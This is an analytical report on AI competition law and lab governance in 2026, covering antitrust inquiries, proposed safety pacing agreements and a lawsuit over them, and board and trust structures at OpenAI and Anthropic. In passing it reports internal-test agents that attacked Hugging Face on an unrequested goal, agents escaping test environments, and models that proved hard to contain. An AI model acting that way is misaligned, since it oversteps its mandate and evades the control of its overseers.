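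After examining partnerships, Britain's CMA is considering whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator set rules for its conduct in advance. AI featured prominently in the responses that *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) described in June. The CMA's main concern is that customers find it too hard to switch, according to *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026). Microsoft can more easily sell its AI assistant to companies that cannot leave the office programs that contain it. A separate British consumer protection investigation is examining whether Microsoft misled subscribers about their options and prices.

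### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI concerns possible violations of consumer-protection law, as a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and is not an antitrust case. The commission began it in the summer of 2026 and made it public on 30 September, the day after technology leaders signed the self-policing accord at the White House. On 14 October it sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the commission plans to make executives testify.

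That law forbids unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, whatever a company's market share. The FTC does not have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic has market power or has excluded a rival. If it wins, it might make them describe their products more honestly or improve their safeguards, but their contracts with cloud companies would remain in force. The inquiry is therefore no evidence that American enforcers consider the laboratories monopolists.

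### Comparing the remedies

The most drastic remedy is separation, which would bar a cloud company from making its own models or owning shares in laboratories that do. This would remove the motive for favouritism, so nobody would have to police daily conduct. It would also end useful cooperation. One participant in the partnerships told the FTC that designing chips together with a model developer had given better performance for the money. Separating the model from the application would be even harder, because ChatGPT and the model behind it are nearly one product. Besanson would keep separation as a last resort.

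Non-discrimination rules require companies to serve rivals as well as they serve themselves, without breaking the companies up. To check compliance, Besanson proposes that an auditor send identical requests through a company's own application and through the service it sells to developers, then compare speed, errors and limits over several months. Any differences would need careful interpretation. In spring 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied any deliberate shift, and an ordinary chip shortage would have looked the same from outside.

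A non-discrimination rule also needs an exception for dangerous models. Anthropic gave Mythos to only about twelve partners. This limit may be prudent, but it may also give those partners a commercial advantage. Besanson would allow such limits if a company publishes its reasons, gives access to competitors with a comparable need and states the conditions for a wider release. Anthropic met these tests in April, and its partners included Google and Microsoft.

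Interoperability makes it easier for rivals to move their work to another supplier when service declines. This raises η in the model, because a supplier loses money if it mistreats rivals and they leave. Interoperability requires less work from officials than a permanent duty of equal treatment, but it works only where the obstacle to switching is technical. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey of American IT leaders in which customers said they stayed with Microsoft's cloud largely to avoid extra fees. Compatible software would not help them if the licence still cost more on another company's cloud.

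Merger control can stop a harmful link before it forms, so no court has to separate the companies afterwards. But many deals fall outside it. An FTC study found that five large technology companies made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report in advance. More recently, Microsoft, Google and Amazon licensed technology from Inflection, Character.AI and Adept respectively, and hired the start-ups' leaders without buying the companies. Nvidia's arrangement with Groq is similar. Authorities can close this gap only if they judge deals by their effect rather than their legal form.

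Non-discrimination rules and merger control seem the best combination for the links that the FTC described. They leave laboratories free to raise money from cloud companies, which separation might prevent, and they target the conduct that would turn an investment into a means of shutting out rivals.

### Cases that take longer than a model generation

The usual objection is that antitrust cases are too slow. Besanson estimates that a case takes five to ten years, while a frontier model can become outdated in months. A 2032 ruling on which company dominated models in 2026 would be out of date.

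The objection that antitrust remedies arrive too late is right about models but much weaker about the commercial and technical links around them, which last longer. A remedy aimed at those links can arrive late and still matter. Anthropic's first spending commitment to Amazon ran for five years, long enough for several generations of models. Nvidia estimated that four million developers were using CUDA in 2023, and they will not all rewrite their programs when a better model appears. If Nvidia buys Hugging Face, it will own the platform regardless of which laboratory leads in 2030.

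Some tools are also faster than a lawsuit. A merger review happens before the companies combine, and Nvidia does not expect to complete its purchase until the first half of 2027. If the CMA gives Microsoft strategic market status, the regulator can set rules for the company without first proving a violation in court. Scrutiny alone may change behaviour. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while several authorities were examining the partnership, though it may have had other reasons.

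The drawback of acting early is that officials must predict harm instead of proving it, and Thierer's doubts about what officials know apply fully to such predictions. If an authority had blocked Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2023 to protect competition, Anthropic might have had too little money to become a serious competitor.

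## The case for letting rival labs agree on safety limits

In 2026 the heads of several frontier AI firms argued that competition, which antitrust enforcers regard as the remedy for private power, was also a source of danger. A lab that takes extra time to test a model may lose customers to one that does not, so every lab hurries, including those whose managers would prefer to wait. On this view, rivals should be able to agree to slow down together, although American law may forbid this.

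In a hypothetical market, two labs can each hurry or wait. Each lab that hurries adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each lab $50 billion, an average loss of $5 billion apiece. A lab that hurries while the other waits also takes $8 billion of sales from it. If both wait, neither gains or loses anything. If only one hurries, it gains $3 billion (8 − 5) and the other loses $13 billion (8 + 5). If both hurry, neither wins extra sales and each loses $10 billion. Each lab does better by hurrying whatever the other does (3 against 0, or −10 against −13), so both hurry, and each takes a loss it would have avoided if both had waited.

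This trap exists only while the sales at stake exceed a lab's own expected loss. If the accident cost each lab $100 billion, hurrying alone would bring in $8 billion and cost $10 billion, so a sensible lab would wait even without an agreement. The case for coordination is therefore strongest for harms that fall mainly on outsiders, because a lab bears little of the loss. Any agreement also needs checking, because in the first version of the example each lab can still gain $3 billion by secretly breaking its promise.

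### From the June essay to 12 September

In June, Anthropic's in-house institute suggested slower development in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor. The company did not think the industry had reached that point, but it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A lab that stopped alone would only give the lead to another, and appeals to conscience have a poor record. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs in 2023 to suspend large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab stopped.

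On 28 July employees of the rival labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures a day later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, which is easier to agree on than when to use those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

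By September Amodei wanted to use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons on 12 September. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. And the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had worked together fanatically on something nobody had asked them to do, which more capable agents might repeat on a far larger scale within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes three steps:

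1. Each frontier AI firm gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that somebody independent can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

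Training would continue during the slowdown. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults researchers now need to study, but that an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk. Felstead cites an estimate by the evaluation institute METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, a year's delay would amount to three doublings, so researchers would be studying systems that could complete tasks only an eighth as long as those they would otherwise face.

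The second step raises an antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). He explicitly asks for permission for the labs to talk, but his proposal also seems to need permission for them to limit progress, which goes much further. Much of the later quarrel comes from this ambiguity.

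The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly backed the proposals. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, although he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

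### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff must prove an agreement. When OpenAI suspended some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, it acted alone, so Section 1 did not apply, even if the delay hurt its customers. If OpenAI had agreed with Google that both would stop, Section 1 could have applied.

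Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. Two labs that jointly pay for a safety laboratory might well win such a case, since the laboratory may produce research that neither would have paid for alone. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering the justifications. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or produce less, which are so likely to hurt customers that examining their effects in each case would waste time.

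Safety is hard to use as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that judges could not exempt a profession because its members thought competition too dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more leniently, since its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. Perhaps, but bad engineering also endangers people who never hired the engineer.

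### Incident reports, test standards and training caps

If the labs agreed to tell one another within three days whenever an agent escaped its test environment, and to explain how it got out, the others could fix the same weakness. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to such an agreement, because every lab would remain free to build and sell what it likes. A report that revealed an unreleased model's abilities or launch date could help rivals coordinate their own launches, but the labs can leave such details out. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Reports of escaped agents are very similar to that kind of information.

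A common test standard is a little riskier. The labs might agree on how to measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Courts normally judge standards by their effects too, and a shared test lets customers and officials compare models. But the firms that write a standard can use it against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote against allowing plastic pipe in its electrical code. They won the vote, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1988. Labs that sell closed models could do something similar by writing a test that only closed models could pass. If the labs also promised never to release a model that failed, they would be agreeing to a conditional limit on output, and the legal risk would rise sharply.

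If four labs agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power for a year, this would look like the textbook antitrust offence of competitors agreeing to produce less. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a subtler arrangement, which Felstead analyses. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

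The legal risk of this scheme depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, a plaintiff has little to sue over. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the labs have a better defence than with a mutual pact, though one firm's failed test would still delay another firm's product. A formal promise to one another carries the most risk. The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove an agreement.

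Altman was therefore probably right that the labs could start without an exemption if they began with incident reports and tests. It would be reckless for them to agree to a training cap without one.

### Ways to get permission

The simplest form of permission is a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to sue over a plan the company has described. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked an anonymous panel of antitrust experts about AI safety agreements. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in this sort of guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" answers. The agencies have promised speed before, pledging in 2020 to answer requests about the pandemic within a week. The panel is too small to represent the profession, though a business lobby had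 no obvious reason to fill it with sceptics.

A letter protects a company only from the agency that wrote it. Customers can still sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. If Amodei's "waiver" is something the executive branch could issue alone, it would reassure the labs' lawyers much less than the word suggests. Broader guidance wouldn't block such suits either, although judges may find it persuasive. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants these to state when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

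Congress can also block private suits. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with a narrow exemption for labs that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress had enacted no exemption by mid-September. An exemption like Banks and Schiff's would cover incident reports, which need it least, but would leave a training cap as exposed to antitrust suits as before.

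Government direction offers stronger protection, provided that it is compulsory. If a statute obliged developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a lab that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Official encouragement is not enough. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and when prosecuted they pointed out that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940. Labs that treated the White House accord of 29 September as permission for a training cap would be taking a similar risk.

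The Defense Production Act, a less familiar route, lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Participants who keep to the terms have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. It would suit a safety agreement fairly well, but an administration would use it only if it wanted such an agreement.

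States may be able to legalize safety agreements between labs without federal action, as Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but later cases require a clearly stated policy and active supervision by the state, so a legislature cannot simply declare private deals lawful. California, for example, would need officials who could judge whether a training cap was sensible. The Trump administration, which has already issued an order against state AI laws, would probably resist.

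Permission from the American government would not protect the labs from competition law abroad. Constantin observes that in Europe they have nobody to ask for a waiver. Companies there must generally judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception to EU competition law, and EU regulators can later disagree.

Even so, the labs have considerable room to cooperate on safety. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to ease the labs' fear of liability. The practising lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing avenues allow more joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

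### The class action

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. *Buist v. Anthropic* is a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

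Small losses per subscriber can add up to large damages in a case like this. In a hypothetical example, if a slowdown took 5 per cent off the value of a $20 monthly subscription, each subscriber would lose $1 a month, or $3 once damages are tripled. For ten million subscribers, that comes to $360 million a year. Potential damages on this scale help to explain why a company's lawyers might object to an agreement that its researchers consider harmless.

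According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint's evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent.

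Public statements can prove an agreement, but a court will want more than several companies endorsing the same idea. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work, which goes beyond endorsement. Much then depends on what the labs were working on. A court would judge cooperation on evaluators or tests by its effects, and only an agreed limit on improvement comes close to conduct that it would condemn outright. The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed, but they sued six days after the essay appeared, when a slower pace could hardly have affected their subscriptions. In early December the case was probably still in its opening stage, when defendants usually ask the judge to dismiss it.

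The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption. Yet their use of the waiver request is unfortunate, because labs have a reason to stop asking for permission if asking counts as evidence of guilt.

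### Objections to the waiver

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The combination is worse than either request alone, because costly regulations can keep new competitors out and an exemption can let existing ones stop competing. On the same day, two Republican senators spoke out against exemptions even for discussions of AI safety (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*).

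The administration's criticism sharpened in October, as Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a profitable company from competitors. Law360 reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond "certain kinds of safety conversations". The labs may have asked for more in private than Amodei did in public, or officials may have preferred to attack the larger request.

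Amodei's position also invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. How far a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on its design. A ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, while a limit on the rate of improvement would roughly preserve the labs' relative positions. Amodei's phrase about limits on the rate of progress sounds closer to the latter. Neither design would bind labs outside the agreement, including the Chinese ones, so the leader would still take some risk.

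The objection that safety agreements would shield leading labs from competition is strong against a broad antitrust exemption. A pact on training or release dates could preserve the labs' current ranking and leave customers with worse products, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a delay served safety or the labs' commercial interests. The objection is much weaker against a waiver for sharing incident reports, which keeps no competitor out, especially if smaller labs receive the reports too.

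A narrow waiver is more open to the objection that it is unnecessary. If most safety conversations are already lawful, an exemption adds little beyond certainty, and a review letter might provide enough of that. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts would leave the work to a standard-setting organisation under existing law. Another feared that once safety could justify a loss of competition, companies would seek exemptions for other social and economic goals.

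Even a narrow waiver can shelter collusion, which may make products less safe. American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to develop pollution controls jointly. The Justice Department sued them in 1969 for using the arrangement to delay the devices, and they settled that year. AI labs with permission to discuss standards could likewise agree on an easy test, so that none of them had to spend more on safety than the rest. Amodei has long hoped that labs would compete to be the safest, and such an agreement would weaken that competition.

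Opponents of an exemption can still want the labs to talk. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the companies' request as "a ruse", yet proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington has "real leadership". Trade associations already take sensible precautions, such as setting a fixed agenda, keeping minutes, and having a lawyer stop anyone who discusses prices or launch dates. AI labs should also be barred from discussing computing budgets. With such precautions, and preferably an official in the room, the labs could start sharing information about incidents and working on tests under present law, and a narrow statutory exemption would do little harm.

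Precautions like these would not make a privately agreed training cap acceptable. The cap is meant to restrict what the labs produce, so a narrow waiver would not cover it, and a broad one would let the companies choose their own limit. If society needs a cap, elected officials should set it. Amodei had already suggested in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

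By November Amodei had moved further in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under such a law, the labs would not need a waiver to slow down together. But Congress would set the pace instead of the labs, and it might choose one that Anthropic dislikes.

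## How the firms govern themselves, and proposals to change it

Unless Congress sets a pace for AI development, each firm's managers and directors will decide what to train and when to release it. Some reformers therefore want to change who sits on the board, what directors may consider and who can overrule the chief executive. A company's staff are the first to see an alarming test result and can act on it the same day. Internal control also requires no new law, and it avoids giving officials influence over a model's answers, one of Thierer's fears about state control.

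The people who would have to stop a release usually profit from it. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Much depends on whether anyone outside management can enforce the commitment, which varies widely among the leading American developers.

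### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's control over its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, where it operates, had a say because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed its plan and kept the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the new plan, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing.

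The foundation appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, this power is tied to a special class of shares, which only the foundation's board can decide to give up. The company needs the foundation's written consent to rewrite its mission, to sell itself or, in most cases, to issue other shares that vote in board elections.

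The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but is not one of its directors. When deciding safety or security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

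Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions. The group, which had campaigned against the restructuring, thought the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first proposal.

The foundation's supervision of the company is weak because the conditions require only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. The rest can serve on both boards and so supervise themselves. The foundation also owned about 26 per cent of the company at the restructuring, and the money it can give away depends on the value of that stake. The mission rule sets no standard of safety, so a director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits from faster AI can approve a risky model without considering money. An easy reform would be to require that most of the foundation's directors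 have no seat on the company's board.

California has some power over OpenAI through an agreement that the company cannot end alone. OpenAI's foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker rights for its special shares. The state can also hire experts at the foundation's expense and take disputes to a San Francisco court. Private citizens have a harder time challenging the company. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, but a donor must first show that the company violated one of his own rights. An attorney general does not have to show this, because the office already represents the charity's beneficiaries.

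### Anthropic's trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI research, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

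Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a model release themselves. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the company's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss Dario Amodei. The threat of replacing directors might be enough in a slow dispute, but the company could start selling a model before the trustees had found a new director.

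The founders may also be able to bypass the trust. Their special share gives them a majority on general matters, and Anthropic is giving its other employees a class of shares that votes only on limited questions. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, its independence depends on the people it is supposed to restrain.

OpenAI has a stricter rule on safety than Anthropic, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit even when they decide whether a model is safe. But Anthropic's overseers are more independent, because its trustees hold no financial stake in the firm and do not sit on the board they choose. A firm with OpenAI's rule and trustees like Anthropic's would have stronger safeguards than either.

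### Google and SpaceXAI

Google and SpaceXAI have no foundation or trust above them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so they can decide any election of its directors when they agree. Google's managers decide on releases unless the board intervenes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the leaders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had spent years asking for an independent legal structure and that Google had refused.

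SpaceX's board could only briefly stop Musk from releasing a version of Grok, because he can replace most of its members.

Founder control has one advantage for safety, which is that a founder with a majority can turn down a profitable release and shareholders cannot dismiss him for it. But this protects the public only while the founder is cautious, and nobody can correct him if he stops being cautious.

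### OpenAI's board crisis of 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to do so. Within days more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. After five days the board gave way and reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him left. His dismissal and return set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

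In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. This is a little unfair, since the board did try once. The attempt failed because the staff and Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud supplier, could have carried on without the board.

The 2025 conditions strengthen the foundation's legal powers, but they cannot stop employees from leaving. The foundation may still find its new powers easier to use, because staff would accept a committee holding back one model for a month far more readily than a board dismissing a popular chief executive without explaining why.

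### A dropped promise and a shelved model

From 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic may be right that pausing alone only helps its rivals. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition was increasing that disadvantage. It could do so because it had written the promise itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a stronger check if the company had to get the trust's consent and give public notice before weakening a safety pledge.

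OpenAI provides better evidence that internal controls can work. On 28 September it called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said the next day, according to the Associated Press.

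OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up sales of a nearly finished product, but the loss was modest because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. As far as outsiders know, the managers made the decision themselves. The episode therefore gives little idea of what would happen if Kolter's committee tried to stop a model that Altman wanted to sell.

### The White House accord of 29 September

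The day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Musk for SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell other firms' models through their cloud services, did not sign.

Each company promised to build "robust internal controls" over its models and to have an internal team monitor their safety. It also promised to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The Associated Press reported that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

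The accord has no legal force. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, while Trump called them "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

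*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that an administration task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told the labs to report incidents. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish, and as of early December the accord had produced no known audit.

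The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will check. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a careless company had followed its own lax rules. The company chooses and pays the auditor too. Financial auditing has the same flaw, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books shortly before Enron collapsed. But the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and regulators can punish auditors for poor work. An AI auditor's approval would mean little without common standards and a right to publish its findings.

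The board committees will vary even more. At SpaceX or Meta, the nominally independent members will owe their seats to Musk or Zuckerberg.

Voluntary promises can have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that falsely advertised that auditors had approved its safeguards, but it could not make the company adopt a better standard. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force.

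### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

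The signatories include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. The two are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement proposes no remedy.

Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's June position largely unchanged in its prospectus, where the company commits to admitting outside evaluators but treats any slowdown as a matter for the whole industry. He also reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The charge that Anthropic is racing is therefore largely fair by its own account. The claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair, because it published the change.

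The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if Anthropic held back. Its participation may reduce the danger if its rivals would otherwise build the same systems just as fast and with less care. But a strong competitor usually makes its rivals hurry, and if Anthropic does so, its good intentions may not make up for the extra speed. Neither the statement nor Anthropic's prospectus settles this.

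The economist Oliver Hart, who also signed the statement, won a Nobel prize for relevant work that the statement does not use. Hart showed that because no contract can foresee every situation, much depends on who has the right to decide what it leaves open. A safety pledge leaves a lot open, such as how much risk is too much and which test results should stop a launch. At Anthropic, managers answer these questions first, under a board that trustees and founders choose. Changing who answers them would probably do more for safety than making the company describe itself more modestly.

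### Models that stay inside the company

Six days after the statement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The models had proved hard to contain or control even in internal tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the options that Axios said staff were debating: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products to a limited number of outsiders, or no longer training more powerful models.

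OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from an internal test. OpenAI's safety committee could in principle have intervened, because its remit covers the development of models as well as their release.

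Keeping the best models for internal use would also add to the firms' power. A lab could use its strongest system to speed up its own research while customers, competitors and independent testers saw only weaker ones. Customers could not switch away from the strongest system, because it would not be for sale, and outsiders would find it harder to judge how far ahead the lab was.

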